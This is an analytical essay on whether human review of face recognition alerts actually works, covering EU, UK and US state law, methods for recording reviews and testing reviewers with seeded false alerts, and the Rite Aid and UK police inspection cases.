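Article 14 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring reviewers to know how well the system works. It covers high-risk AI, including systems that identify people at a distance by their faces. Companies that supply high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Where appropriate, the people overseeing a system must be able to understand its capacities and limitations, interpret its output, reject it and stop the system.

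Article 13 requires the instructions to state the system's accuracy, the measure used, and known circumstances that could affect that accuracy. Where appropriate, they must also cover performance for particular groups. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers who have the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

A diligent police force could therefore give its reviewers real test results. But the supplier's figures will be error rates from its own tests, and these can't show what share of alerts will be correct on a street in Lyon. Articles 13 and 14 don't expressly require the force to measure that share.

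Article 14 also requires that overseers be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on the system. But awareness may not change what they do. Fysh and Bindemann's students knew that some labels were wrong, and the wrong labels still swayed them.

The Act sets a stricter rule for face recognition used to identify people at a distance: nobody may act on an identification until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have "separately verified and confirmed" it. The rule doesn't cover one-to-one checks, such as a passport gate that compares a traveller with their passport photograph. The Act's introductory notes add that the two people may work for different organisations, that one of them may be the system's operator, and that an automatic log can be enough to record their checks.

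The benefit of a second check depends heavily on what "separately" means, which the Act doesn't define. If the second reviewer saw the first one's answer and copied it, the organisation could still log two names, but the second check would add nothing.

EU or national law can also exempt police, border, immigration and asylum authorities from the two-person rule if it considers the rule disproportionate. A blanket exemption would remove the second check where a mistake can lead to an arrest. It would make more sense to exempt urgent live alerts, which may give an officer only seconds to act, and keep the rule for retrospective searches, where an investigator often has days. The exemption covers only the second reviewer, and the Act separately bars the police from taking a decision with an adverse legal effect based solely on a system's output.

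Organisations don't have to follow Article 14 for these systems until 2 December 2027. The EU postponed the date from August 2026 through amendments described in the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

### Washington and other American states

Washington state's law on face recognition, *Chapter 43.386 RCW Facial Recognition*, defines meaningful review as review or oversight by one or more people who have had the required training and have authority to alter the decision. State and local agencies must provide it for decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, including those in criminal justice.

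A trained officer with the power to reject a match could meet this definition by glancing at the match and approving it. The definition doesn't specify what he should examine, how long he should take, or whether he has to finish before the agency acts.

The rest of the chapter sets stronger requirements. Training has to cover what the system can and can't do and how to interpret its results. An agency has to test the system in operational conditions before using face recognition for significant decisions. The supplier must make independent testing possible, and if a test finds a material unfair difference between groups, the supplier has 90 days to develop a plan and put it into effect.

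The agency must also hold a public comment period and at least three community meetings, then publish an accountability report at least 90 days before it starts using the system. The report must include information on the rate of false matches and explain how the agency will deal with independently measured error rates above 1%.

The chapter doesn't specify what the 1% is a percentage of, and the possible meanings are very different. Suppose detectives run 1,000 searches and the suspect is in the database for half of them. If the system finds him in 90% of those searches and returns a stranger in 1% of the others, it produces 450 correct leads and five false ones. But if it wrongly matches 1% of the photographs it compares with the suspect, a single search of a million photographs returns about 10,000 strangers.

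Washington requires agencies to produce evidence that a reviewer could use, but it doesn't require them to show the reviewer that evidence. The training on "limitations" could include the operational test results, or only a general warning that face recognition makes mistakes. A legislature could close this gap by requiring the agency to show reviewers its latest test results with each match.

Colorado adopted much of Washington's approach in 2022, including a nearly identical definition of meaningful human review. Copying the definition copied its weakness too.

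That year, Virginia instead set a minimum standard for the software. The algorithm must have found at least 98% of true matches in a relevant NIST test, with minimal variation between demographic groups. This does test the system, but the 98% figure doesn't measure false matches. Suppose police run 100 searches and the suspect is in the database for 50 of them. A system that ranks the right person first in 49 of those 50 reaches 98%. If it also returns someone for each of the other 51 searches, 51 of the 100 top-ranked faces are wrong.

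Virginia bars police from using a match to establish probable cause in a sworn warrant application, while Washington only bars them from using a match as the sole basis for probable cause. Virginia's rule is stricter about what police may rely on, but it could leave a judge unaware that a suspect's name came from face recognition, so police there should disclose this another way.

### What each test requires

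| Law or guidance | When a person must review | What the reviewer must know about reliability |
|---|---|---|
| UK GDPR, with the ICO's draft criteria | Before the decision affects anyone | The system's limitations and risks, but no figure |
| UK police rules | Usually before, sometimes afterwards | Not specified |
| UK intelligence services | A person needs only an opportunity to intervene | Nothing |
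| EU GDPR guidelines | As part of the decision | Enough to be competent |
| EU passenger data judgment | Before the unit passes on a match | Objective review criteria, but no error rate |
| EU AI Act | Before action, normally by two people for face recognition | Capacities and limitations, with accuracy figures in the instructions |
| Washington state | Not specified | Capabilities and limitations, from training |

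Several of these laws require somebody to test the software, but none expressly requires an organisation to show that its reviewers can catch the software's mistakes.

### Green's objection to human oversight

Ben Green, an American researcher on government algorithms, argues that this kind of law can make matters worse. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies calling for human oversight. Some restricted solely automated decisions, some preserved human discretion, and others required meaningful human involvement.

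Green argues that people generally can't do what these policies ask of them. They follow bad advice, reject good advice and struggle to judge how reliable an algorithm is. Green also argues that the policies make faulty systems seem more respectable than they are. An agency can answer any criticism of its software by pointing to the person who checks its results. When something goes wrong, the agency and the supplier can blame that person and keep using the system.

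British and American officials have given answers of this kind. After tests found bias in the Police National Database's algorithm, British officials said they were confident that training and existing practices protected the public. A Florida sheriff called Robert Dillon's arrest "a people problem". In the Home Office's November 2026 announcement, Neil Basu, a former head of counter-terrorism policing, gave "a real police officer making the final decision" as one reason for confidence in live facial recognition. He also mentioned legal safeguards and independent oversight. An officer's involvement, though, is reassuring only if officers catch mistakes.

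The face-matching experiments support much of Green's first claim. Passport officers given lists of similar faces did no better than untrained people, and students matched faces less accurately when the screen showed a wrong answer. A law that relies on reviewers' training and authority does little about either problem.

But the claim is too broad if it covers every kind of review. An officer who can't tell two lookalikes apart can still check a driving licence or find out where a suspect was that day, if he has time and permission.

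Green's second claim fits some of the laws better than others. It fits the British test for the intelligence services well, because an opportunity for human review satisfies that test even if nobody takes it. Washington's definition of meaningful review has the same weakness if an agency relies on it alone. The Washington chapter as a whole is harder to criticize for using human review to hide faulty software, because it requires agencies to test the system and publish information about false matches.

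Dropping the requirement for human review wouldn't solve the problem either. A shop that could lawfully act on alerts without review would have even less reason to check them, and Choudhury would have been no safer if software had issued the order to arrest him.

### Showing that the review works

A better reply to Green is that human review can work, but organisations should have to prove that it does before they rely on it. Green largely agrees. He proposes that an agency should first justify using the algorithm at all, then show evidence that people can oversee it as planned. The public or its representatives would have to approve the plan before the agency went ahead.

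*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) argues that an effective reviewer needs enough power over the system and its effects, access to the relevant information, self-control, and intentions that suit the role. The laws described above mostly provide the power, at least on paper. They do less to ensure that the reviewer has the right information, and very little about a guard who is exhausted or afraid of his manager.

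An organisation could test some of this directly. In the earlier system, reviewers would have to pass fewer than 2% of false alerts for nine in ten of the passed alerts to be right. The organisation could show them 150 false alerts of the kind the software produces, mixed with true ones. If they passed none of the false alerts, it could be about 95% confident that they would pass fewer than 2%. If they passed 30, it would know that the review wasn't accurate enough and that it needed a stricter threshold or better evidence.

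People who know they are being tested in such a trial may be more careful than they are at the end of a night shift, and they risk nothing by rejecting an alert. The organisation would therefore have to keep testing them at work. A small shop might never collect 150 false alerts, but its supplier could gather them from many shops.

None of the laws above clearly requires a trial like this. Washington's accountability report resembles Green's proposal because the public can comment before an agency starts using the system. But the agency only has to test the software, and the local council or other legislative body receives the report but doesn't have to approve it. The passenger data judgment made a system's suitability depend on whether its human review worked, though the court didn't require the units to test reviewers beforehand.

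The AI Act could come closest in practice to requiring meaningful review. Suppliers will have to design their systems so that people can oversee them "effectively". A regulator could reasonably ask for evidence that people can do so, or it could accept a reject button, a training course and a warning about automation bias as enough. The text allows either reading, and the regulator's choice will matter more to the person flagged than whether one reviewer or two signed the log.

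## Recording each review and measuring whether it works

An organisation that relies on reviewers to catch false alerts should be able to show an outsider that they catch them. It needs a record of what each reviewer examined, and tests in which it already knows the answer. Records can't replace the tests, because a reviewer can describe a careful comparison and still be wrong about who the person is.

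### What a record should hold

The ICO's draft guidance calls for a record of how a person took part in the decision, but it doesn't list what the record should include. OSAC's *Standard Guide for Facial Image Comparison Documentation* (2024), a proposed US forensic standard, is more specific. Under it, an examiner keeps the original images and any edited versions, and writes down each editing step. The examiner also records whether the images are good enough to compare, which features each one shows, and the software's vendor, version and settings. For a database search, the record includes how many candidates the software returned and where the chosen one ranked.

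If nobody verified the comparison, or if there are no citable measurements of performance, the report must say so. Many shops would find this awkward to print on every alert, but it would be useful to whoever had to act on one.

The guide may still change, since NIST lists it as sent to the standards body ASTM for further development. It also leaves out two things that guards and officers should record, the similarity score and the time the review took, and its only entry for the outcome is an undefined "disposition".

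An auditor needs the score and threshold to see whether an alert was borderline. If the organisation later discovers a fault in one version of the software, it can use the version number to find every alert that version raised. The record should contain copies of both images, since a link to a watchlist entry stops working when someone removes the entry. The reviewer should add which features he compared, how he explained any differences, what he learned from outside the images, and why he decided as he did. Later, someone has to fill in what happened next and whether the alert was right. (For a name match or a fraud flag, the data behind the alert takes the place of the photographs.)

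Software can reduce the work of recording each review by filling in the images, score, threshold, version and times. In Wood Green, the Met's system raised an alert about every 14 minutes, which would leave an officer time to write a few lines after each one.

The record should lock once the reviewer has decided, and anyone who adds to it later should have to sign and date the addition. In *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025) warn that an organisation can justify almost any form of oversight in hindsight. A reviewer can justify a single decision the same way. After a wrongful arrest, he may sincerely remember weighing facial differences that he never noticed.

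### One alert, two records

Suppose a live face recognition system flags a man in a shopping street as someone wanted on a warrant, and an officer stops him and then lets him go. Here are two invented records of that alert.

| | First record | Second record |
|---|---|---|
| Images | See watchlist entry 4471 | Copies of the video frame and the 2019 custody photograph |
| Score and threshold | 0.71 | 0.71, threshold 0.64. Hidden until I had compared the faces |
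| Software | Blank | Version 5.2, settings of 3 March |
| Image quality | Good | Video frame sharp, head turned slightly, left ear visible. Custody photograph clear but seven years old |
| Features compared | Hair, eyes, nose, mouth, chin | Nose and brow look alike. Left ear lobe joined to the cheek in the custody photograph, apparently free in the video |
| Differences explained | None | Heavier jaw could be age. Ear lobe could be the angle, but I doubt it |
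| Outside evidence | High score | Control room says the warrant is current. Entry lists a tattoo on the left hand, not visible on camera |
| Decision and reasons | Approved. Clear match | Approved a conversation only. Strong resemblance, ear unexplained |
| Time taken | 4 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Reviewer | Control van | Officer 218, no second reviewer |
| Action | Stopped | Officer asked his name and looked at his hand. No tattoo. Driving licence in another name |
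| Outcome | No further action | False alert, confirmed from the licence. Man left after three minutes |

The first record would fit almost any alert. It doesn't include the photographs, so nobody can check "clear match" against them. The reviewer claims to have compared five features in four seconds, and he counts the high score as independent evidence although it comes from the same two images. "Control van" doesn't identify who made the decision. "No further action" could mean that the officer stopped the wrong man, or that he stopped the right one and settled the matter on the spot.

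A stranger could check the second reviewer's notes against the two pictures. The notes include a feature that counts against the match, which someone who had already decided to approve it would have had little reason to look for. Doubt about the ear led the reviewer to approve a conversation rather than an arrest. Afterwards, the organisation knows that the alert was false and can include it in the system's error rate.

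Still, neither record proves how well the reviewer can compare faces. A skilled reviewer may see the answer in four seconds and write almost nothing, while a lazy one can paste in a stock description. An auditor can catch the pasting by searching for identical wording and checking some of the notes against the pictures. But the organisation has to test reviewers to find out whether they can spot a lookalike.

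### The regulator's audit toolkit

The ICO's *Human review*, part of the regulator's audit toolkit, sets out what an auditor would expect to find. Organisations should log each time a reviewer overrides the system and why, and give reviewers manageable caseloads. They should also write a test plan that covers how they choose samples, the sample size, and how much error they will accept, and report the test results to senior managers.

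A log of overrides contains only the alerts that reviewers rejected. If a reviewer approves 45 out of 50 false alerts, the log will show only the five he correctly rejected. To address this, a separate part of the toolkit recommends that organisations log reviewers' decisions generally, along with what the reviewers considered.

The toolkit doesn't specify how many cases make a manageable caseload. In airport security, by contrast, the EU limits baggage screeners to 20 minutes of X-ray image inspection at a time. But little is known about how screeners' performance changes over a session, according to *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints*.

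An auditor should read the override log alongside reviewers' caseloads. From 2014 to 2019, advisers in Polish job centres had formal authority to override software that sorted job seekers into categories. According to Simmons & Simmons' *EDPS Publishes Report on Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making*, heavy workloads, poor training, unclear guidelines and pressure from the organisation often kept them from using it effectively. In an office like that, an auditor can learn very little about the software from a short list of overrides.

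Samples should include approvals as well as rejections, because a reviewer may treat them differently. The ICO's *Meaningful human involvement* describes how a recruiting manager may weigh up a successful candidate's answers but reject someone else with a click because of a low automated score. With face alerts, a careless decision is more likely to be an approval.

The toolkit also suggests "mystery shopping", in which the organisation deliberately gives reviewers misleading information to check that their input is meaningful. With face recognition, the simplest way is to insert a false alert and see whether the reviewer approves it. The ICO lists mystery shopping only as an option to consider, but it deserves a stronger recommendation because it is the toolkit's most direct test of whether reviewers follow the machine when it is wrong.

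Organisations may prefer a checklist, which costs much less than a test. The EDPS (2026), the data protection supervisor for the EU's own institutions, has published one for human oversight, though it warns that the list is not a formal compliance tool. Langer and colleagues give examples of items a checklist might include: whether reviewers have had training, whether they have been told about automation bias, and whether there is a stop button. A shop could tick all three and still not know whether its guards ever catch a false alert.

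Langer and colleagues also describe the drawbacks of testing. It takes money and expertise, the results may not carry over to another setting, and it is unclear how often to repeat it when the software or the staff change. They suggest combining the two methods, for example by testing where a checklist is inconclusive. Face recognition is one of the easier cases to test because whether two photographs show the same person has a definite answer, while there are several incompatible definitions of a fair decision.

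### What a rejection rate can show

Suppose 50 of 100 alerts are false, which is about the share the former guard at the Peppermill casino described on some shifts, and reviewers reject five. Even if all five rejections are correct, at least 45 of the 95 approved alerts (47%) are false.

In general, the share of all alerts that are both false and approved is at least

share of alerts that are false − rejection rate

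The same 5% rejection rate would indicate a different problem at the Met, where 0.6% of alerts in the 2026 log were false. Out of 1,000 alerts, six would be false but reviewers would reject 50, so at least 44 of their rejections would be mistakes.

A very low rejection rate is the hardest to interpret. If the Met's reviewers rejected six alerts in 1,000, they might have found all six false ones, or they might have rejected six correct alerts and approved every false one. A high rate can also mislead. If half of all alerts are false, a reviewer who decides by tossing a coin will reject about half the alerts, as a perfect reviewer would, but will approve about 25 false alerts for every 100 alerts reviewed.

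The rejection rate is more useful for comparisons. If one guard rejects 1% of alerts and his colleagues at the same door reject 20%, a manager should look at his cases. If everyone's rate doubles the week after a software update, somebody should check whether the update made the system worse before blaming the reviewers.

A low rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is idle, though. In 2019, the ICO advised organisations to flag reviewers who routinely agree with a system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, according to Data Protection Report. Under this advice, a careful officer who routinely agrees with an accurate system wouldn't be flagged, as long as his records show what he examined. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) likewise recommends reading individual cases alongside the figures, because a high correction rate doesn't necessarily mean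 that oversight is good.

### Timing reviews and repeating them

Short review times can show that a reviewer didn't do the check they claimed to have done. A reviewer can't write up twelve facial features in three seconds, and one who approves 30 alerts in a minute hasn't compared 30 pairs of faces. A long review time shows only that the alert was open on the screen, since the guard may have been serving a customer rather than studying the picture.

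Review times are more informative when an auditor separates approvals from rejections. If a reviewer typically takes a minute to reject an alert and three seconds to approve one, he may be looking closely only when something already bothers him. Managers shouldn't set targets for review time or rejection rate. A reviewer who has to spend 30 seconds on each alert can wait without looking any closer, and one who has to reject a tenth of them may start to reject correct ones.

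A second person can also review a sample of past alerts without seeing the first decision. Suppose the sample contains 100 alerts that the first reviewer approved, ten of which are false. The second reviewer rejects five of the false alerts but approves the other five, because those lookalikes fool him too. He also wrongly rejects nine (10%) of the 90 correct alerts. The two reviewers therefore disagree about 14 alerts, but the first reviewer was right about nine of those, and both reviewers wrongly approved five others.

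So disagreement doesn't measure the error rate, but it does give the organisation 14 cases to investigate with better photographs or evidence from outside the images. It can also reveal a reviewer whose decisions colleagues reject far more often than anyone else's. The ICO's toolkit addresses this risk by calling for a way to overturn decisions if there is one "rogue" reviewer.

### Testing reviewers with alerts known to be wrong

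An organisation can measure reviewers' mistakes directly by seeding alerts it knows to be false. If a reviewer approves ten of 50 seeded alerts, his observed miss rate is 20%. With only 50 tests, the result depends partly on luck, and a 95% confidence interval runs from about 11% to 33%.

In the earlier example, with 18 true alerts and 100 false ones, the reviewer passes on 16.2 of the true ones. Across that range, the share of alerts he passes on that are correct falls from about 60%, if he misses 11% of false alerts, to a third, if he misses 33%. Fifty tests are therefore too few to show whether officers would mostly approach the right people or the wrong ones.

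A reviewer with a perfect test score may still miss some false alerts. Someone who misses 6% of them on average will catch all 50 in a test about one time in 20. Dividing three by the number of false alerts in the test gives a rough upper limit on the true miss rate of a reviewer who caught them all, which is about 6% for 50 alerts and 1% for 300.

Small tests are also unreliable for ranking staff. Suppose one guard misses ten of 50 and another misses five. If both have a true miss rate of 15%, chance alone will produce a gap of five or more about one time in five, so a manager who disciplined the first guard on that evidence could easily be punishing bad luck.

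Test alerts have to be as difficult as real ones. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) explains that whether reviewers detect errors depends on how easy the errors are to spot as well as on the reviewers' ability. The best test material is the system's own false alerts. The organisation can also search for close lookalikes of staff who have volunteered their photographs.

It should also include some correct matches among the test alerts, since a reviewer who rejected everything would otherwise get a perfect score. The system must withdraw each test alert as soon as the reviewer decides, so that officers on the street don't go looking for the person in the picture.

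### Test images at airports

Airports have tested baggage screeners in a similar way for years. The X-ray machine occasionally adds a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a passenger's bag. If the screener presses the button for a suspected threat, the system immediately shows whether it had added an image. If it had, the screener has to inspect the bag again without that image.

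*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analyses about 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at one European airport over four years. The machines added a threat image to 2.9% of bags. The paper examines how many tests it takes to tell good screeners from bad ones, and whether the scores predict performance with real objects.

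They measured reliability, which is the share of the variation in screeners' scores that comes from real differences in ability rather than luck. When the tests were hard enough, about 100 tests per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is sufficient for a first indication. For decisions with consequences, such as compulsory retraining, they recommend a reliability of at least 0.8, which took 214 tests on average. A reliability of 0.9 took 481.

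Longer tests help according to a standard formula. If a test with reliability r becomes k times as long, its new reliability is

k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Doubling a test with a reliability of 0.7 therefore raises it to about 0.82. The formula closely matched the airport's data.

The airport also sent people through security with hidden weapons and dummy bombs, and screeners with better scores on the added images were more likely to find these real objects. But screeners found 79% of the real objects, a smaller share than they found of the added images. In earlier research that Buser and colleagues cite, screeners at another airport thought about a third of the added images looked unrealistic. A reviewer who catches 90% of seeded face alerts may likewise catch a smaller share of real ones.

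The airport's tests also became less useful as scores rose. Once the average reached about 90%, most screeners were close to the maximum score, so the tests could no longer distinguish well between them. The screeners may have improved, or they may have learned to recognise the images. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace the easiest images when this happens. Organisations that test face reviewers should do the same, because a memorable lookalike is a useful test only the first time a reviewer sees it.

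Most face reviewers see far too few alerts to copy the airport's method exactly. If 2.9% of alerts were tests, a reviewer would have to handle about 3,400 alerts to complete 100 tests. The Met's whole live system raised fewer alerts than that from January to mid-October 2026.

A force could instead hold separate test sessions, or combine the results of several officers. If 20 officers each took ten tests and together missed 40 of the 200, the team's miss rate would be 20%, with an interval of roughly 15% to 26%. This would show whether the team's review works, but ten tests would be too few to learn much about any one officer.

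Airports still need the tests with real objects because those tests also cover bag searches and pat-downs. A shop could run a similar test by having a volunteer walk in and sending the guard a false alert about him. The shop would learn whether the guard checks who the volunteer is before telling him to leave, which it can't learn from a test on a screen.

### Finding out how alerts turned out

To interpret a rejection rate, the organisation needs to know how many alerts were false, but it can confirm whether an alert was false in only some cases. Customers whom a guard turns away often leave without giving their names, and people whose alerts a reviewer rejects usually walk on without being identified.

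Suppose a shop approves 200 alerts in a year. It later confirms that 60 were right and 10 were wrong, and never finds out about the other 130. The error rate is 14% among the 70 cases with a known outcome, but it could be anywhere from 5% to 70% among all 200. If the shop counts every unknown case as correct, it will report 5%.

It should record "unknown" as a separate outcome and investigate a random sample of those cases. Someone not involved in the original decision could compare the watchlist picture with the best footage from the visit. Lookalikes would still sometimes fool that person, but the estimate would be better than one that depends on which customers happened to prove who they were.

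The record should also list whether the match identified the right person separately from what officers did next. Officers sometimes take no action on a correct match, as at Wood Green, and they sometimes arrest the wrong person, as happened to Killinger and Choudhury.

Counting complaints is a poor substitute for measuring mistakes. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* points out that people may not complain because they don't know the procedure or fear the consequences. A customer who doesn't know that face recognition flagged him can't complain about it. If one wrongly ejected customer in 50 complains, two complaints in a year would mean about 100 mistakes.

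A shop could reduce this problem by giving everyone it turns away a card explaining that software flagged them and how to challenge the match. Some of these people would be actual thieves, and a few might complain just to cause trouble, but the shop would still find mistakes it would otherwise miss. Rite Aid, by contrast, lacked records of how its alerts turned out.

### How long to keep the pictures

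An auditor needs the pictures to check a comparison, but many of the pictures show people who did nothing wrong. British data protection law doesn't let organisations keep personal data for longer than they need it, so they have to decide in advance what each picture is for and when to delete it.

In its guide, OSAC asks agencies to keep the original images with the case record. In an earlier draft, it left how long to keep them to each agency's retention policy. That policy has to allow for slow cases. Police arrested Robert Dillon nine months after the incident in Jacksonville Beach, so a force that deleted its search images after six months could have lost the evidence of a bad comparison before that comparison led to an arrest.

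The organisation should keep images from approved alerts until the time for complaints and legal claims has passed. It can usually delete images from rejected live alerts much sooner, once it has taken its sample for a second review. Neither record needs the face template, because a human reviewer compares the pictures. After deleting the pictures, the organisation can keep the score, decision, review time and outcome without the person's name, and still calculate its error rates.

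The stored pictures also need protection from new uses. If investigators could search them for suspects, a shopper once flagged by mistake would risk another false match with every search. The organisation should keep the pictures separate from its watchlists and search databases, and give access only to people who audit reviews or handle complaints.

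## What regulators and courts found when they examined real reviews

Regulators and courts usually have to judge human review without the tests described above. They read alert logs and training material, question staff, and ask the organisation to explain how its reviewers decide. This evidence can show that a review doesn't work, but it is much less useful for showing that one does.

### Rite Aid's alerts

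Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, used face recognition in hundreds of its shops between 2012 and 2020. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces US consumer protection law, sued the company in December 2023. In its complaint, the FTC (2023) relied heavily on data that the system and its users recorded from December 2019 to July 2020.

Officially, a person reviewed every alert. The system sent the stored picture, the live picture and an instruction to an employee's work phone, and an employee who believed the match was correct was supposed to follow the instruction. For most stored entries, the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused.

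The FTC could show, without comparing any faces, that many alerts were wrong. In one five-day period, the system raised over 900 alerts for a single watchlist entry, in more than 130 shops across the United States. Even if the person on the watchlist had visited ten shops a day, about 94% of those alerts would have been wrong. Employees still acted on several of the alerts and asked some customers to leave.

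Over the eight months, more than 2,000 alerts followed another alert for the same entry so quickly, and from so far away, that one person could not plausibly have caused both. More than 5,000 alerts came from shops over 100 miles from the shop that had created the entry. Distance alone is weaker evidence of a false match, since a shoplifter can travel or move house, but employees had also complained about false alerts for entries created far away.

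A guard in Philadelphia couldn't have noticed this pattern from his own shop's alerts. Head office could have looked for it across all the shops with a simple, inexpensive check for matches that would have required someone to travel between shops impossibly fast.

Some employees did reject false alerts. In May 2020, staff in the Bronx added a picture that produced more than 1,000 alerts by July, nearly 5% of all alerts in that period. Over 99% of them occurred in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded an outcome for fewer than 3% of these alerts, and every recorded outcome was "Bad Match". The company kept the picture active anyway. Rejecting a false alert protects one customer, but the same picture can flag others until somebody removes it.

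Rite Aid's policy required employees to record an outcome for every alert, but the company didn't enforce it. Over an eight-month period, employees left the outcome blank for about two thirds of alerts, so the company couldn't work out how often its alerts were wrong.

Employees also generally didn't see the similarity score. This may not have been a fault, because reviewers can judge the faces more independently before they know the score. But according to the FTC, low-scoring alerts were more likely to be false and were significantly more common in shops in areas where Black or Asian people were the largest group. Rite Aid didn't act on this pattern, though head office could have raised the threshold or sent low-scoring alerts to a second reviewer.

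### What the employees knew

Rite Aid's policy called for one to two hours of training, but the company almost never checked or obtained any record that employees had received it. The materials often covered only how to use the websites and apps and add people to the watchlist. The FTC alleges that no employee learned how to judge the quality of a live image, how to compare two faces, or how bias can affect the comparison.

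In one case in the complaint, the system matched a Black woman to a picture that employees described as showing "a white lady with blonde hair". The employees called the police and asked the woman to leave before they realised the alert was false. Better training might have helped employees with lookalikes, but they didn't need training to reject this match. They had probably followed the instruction without properly looking at the pictures.

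Rite Aid employees didn't have a reliable way to check identity. The company told them to call out the name on the watchlist entry before asking someone to leave, but in July 2020 most entries lacked a first or last name. Employees recorded thousands of cases in which they asked people to leave because of an entry with no name at all. The company didn't require them to look at identification first.

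Employees also went beyond the instructions in the alerts. When the instruction was only to observe a customer or offer service, they recorded asking the customer to leave more often than observing them. In another case, employees stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match.

The FTC concluded that Rite Aid had no "reasonable basis" for believing that any given alert was likely to be accurate. It did not need to know the system's overall error rate to conclude this, because Rite Aid was telling employees to act against customers without ever having measured how often the alerts were right.

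These are still allegations, because Rite Aid settled and no court tested them. The company said it disagreed with them and had run only a pilot in a limited number of shops. The alert counts would have been hard to dispute if they came straight from the system. That a particular alert was false is often inferred, although the inference is strong when the same entry produces alerts in New York and California on the same day.

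### What the settlement required

The FTC settlement banned Rite Aid from using face recognition for security or surveillance for five years. It also required the company to delete the pictures it had collected for the system and any algorithms developed from them.

If Rite Aid later used any automated biometric security system, it would need a monitoring programme covering testing, training and evaluation. It would also need solid proof of the system's accuracy before using it, according to the FTC's explanation of the order. The company had not asked either of its suppliers for test results, and it had run a pilot without measuring the rate of false alerts. Its contract with the first supplier disclaimed any responsibility for false identifications, while alerts from the second described each match as "PROBABLE" and advised discretion.

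Requiring companies to prove that their alerts are accurate would probably improve image quality more than another written standard, because it would give them a reason to check their pictures. Rite Aid already had a sensible standard, which required stored pictures to show an evenly lit face and both ears, with no glasses and a neutral expression. But the company also trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and its cameras produced their worst pictures at night, when many of the incidents happened. Staff who have to meet both a quota and a quality standard will tend to drop the standard if nobody checks it.

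The order also made it easier for customers to expose mistakes. It required Rite Aid to notify people in writing when it added them to a watchlist or acted against them because of an alert. The company also had to investigate their complaints and reply in writing, which would leave a record. Rite Aid had previously told employees not to reveal that it used face recognition, so a customer whom staff wrongly threw out might not have known to complain about the technology.

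Finally, the order required Rite Aid to shut a system down if it had reason to believe that inaccurate results contributed to a risk of harm to customers. That duty depends on the monitoring programme, because a company that doesn't check for errors will rarely have reason to believe they exist. Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025, so we can't observe how well the order would have worked there.

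### The inspection of British police searches

When British officials said they were confident that training and existing practices made up for the bias in the Police National Database's algorithm, they also asked HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales, to look into it.

Inspectors visited seven police forces, including the Met and the British Transport Police, and the National Crime Agency in March and April 2026, according to LBC's *Police custody photos wrongly kept in facial recognition searches, watchdog warns*. The resulting report, *How police forces and the National Crime Agency use retrospective facial recognition*, came out in November 2026, alongside a Home Office survey of people who use the database.

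The inspectors found that investigators didn't always look for other evidence before they acted on a match. Experienced investigators generally understood that they had to corroborate a match, but some less experienced ones didn't know that a match was intelligence, not evidence. In a small number of cases, officers relied too heavily on a match and took inappropriate investigative action.

Biometric Update reported that less experienced investigators, who least understood the limits of a match, were also more likely to request searches.

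The Home Office survey found similar gaps. Nearly two thirds of respondents couldn't recall any training on face recognition in the past year. A match doesn't meet the legal requirement for evidence of identification, but about a third thought it did or weren't sure. Only 779 people responded, or 13% of those eligible, and they may not be typical. If people who were more interested in the technology were more likely to respond, the rest may know even less.

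Officers also made matches harder to check by uploading blurred pictures and frames with several faces, according to UA.News' *Police inspectorate warns of risk of wrongful arrests due to facial recognition*, which relays a Guardian report. When a frame contained several faces, the software could return an accurate match for a bystander.

The campaign group Big Brother Watch summarised the inspectors' findings more harshly than the inspectorate did. It wrote that some officers treated the scores as entirely accurate, and that forces were not recording how they used the technology, so someone could become a suspect without any documented reason. HMICFRS's press release, *Police forces and the National Crime Agency must improve oversight*, described inconsistent oversight and safeguards. It also warned of misunderstandings about corroboration and said police needed to do more to reduce the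 risk of wrongful arrests.

A missing record of the search does practical harm. If a detective's notes begin with a suspect's name and omit the face recognition search that produced it, a supervisor can't tell that software chose the man for his resemblance to the person in the image before a witness picked him from a line-up.

### Who checked the searches

Forces are supposed to audit 1% of their retrospective searches. The inspectors referred to figures from the National Police Chiefs' Council, which LBC reported:

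| Result of the audit requirement | Forces |
|---|---|
| Audited the required number | 2 |
| Audited more than the required number | 10 |
| Had not appointed an auditor | 7 |
| Had an auditor without access to the database | 2 |
| Sent no return or an incomplete one | 22 |

These add up to 43, the number of territorial forces in England and Wales. A force that checks more searches than it has to still meets the minimum, so by that count 12 forces met it and the other 31 didn't or couldn't show that they had. LBC presented only the two forces in the first row as having audited the correct number.

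Even a force that meets the 1% requirement may learn very little. According to Biometric Update, British police request more than 300,000 retrospective searches a year, but several forces request fewer than 1,000. A force with 900 searches would audit nine. If officers acted without corroboration after one search in 20, nine randomly chosen files would include no such case about 63% of the time, and the force could report a clean audit. The force would need to audit about 59 files for a 95% chance of finding at least one. A small force should therefore audit a minimum number of searches as well as a percentage, and choose more of them from cases in which an officer acted on a match.

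The inspectors could not establish with certainty whether the algorithm's bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests. They would have needed to trace arrests back to searches and find out which arrests were mistaken. Forces often lacked enough management information even to say how much the searches helped their investigations.

The findings undermine the officials' confidence in training and practice. Many officers corroborate matches, and the inspectors found only a few cases of serious over-reliance. But a safeguard that depends on the investigator's experience won't protect people whose cases are assigned to new investigators.

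### What the inspectors asked for

HMICFRS made 16 recommendations on governance, national standards, consistency, supervision and training. Unlike the FTC's settlement, these don't bind anyone by themselves.

The inspectors said every force should have a policy on retrospective searches by the end of June 2027. They said the College of Policing should review training for database users and make sure national investigator training includes guidance on face recognition. They also asked for a review of the audit requirements and a requirement for a statutory code of practice.

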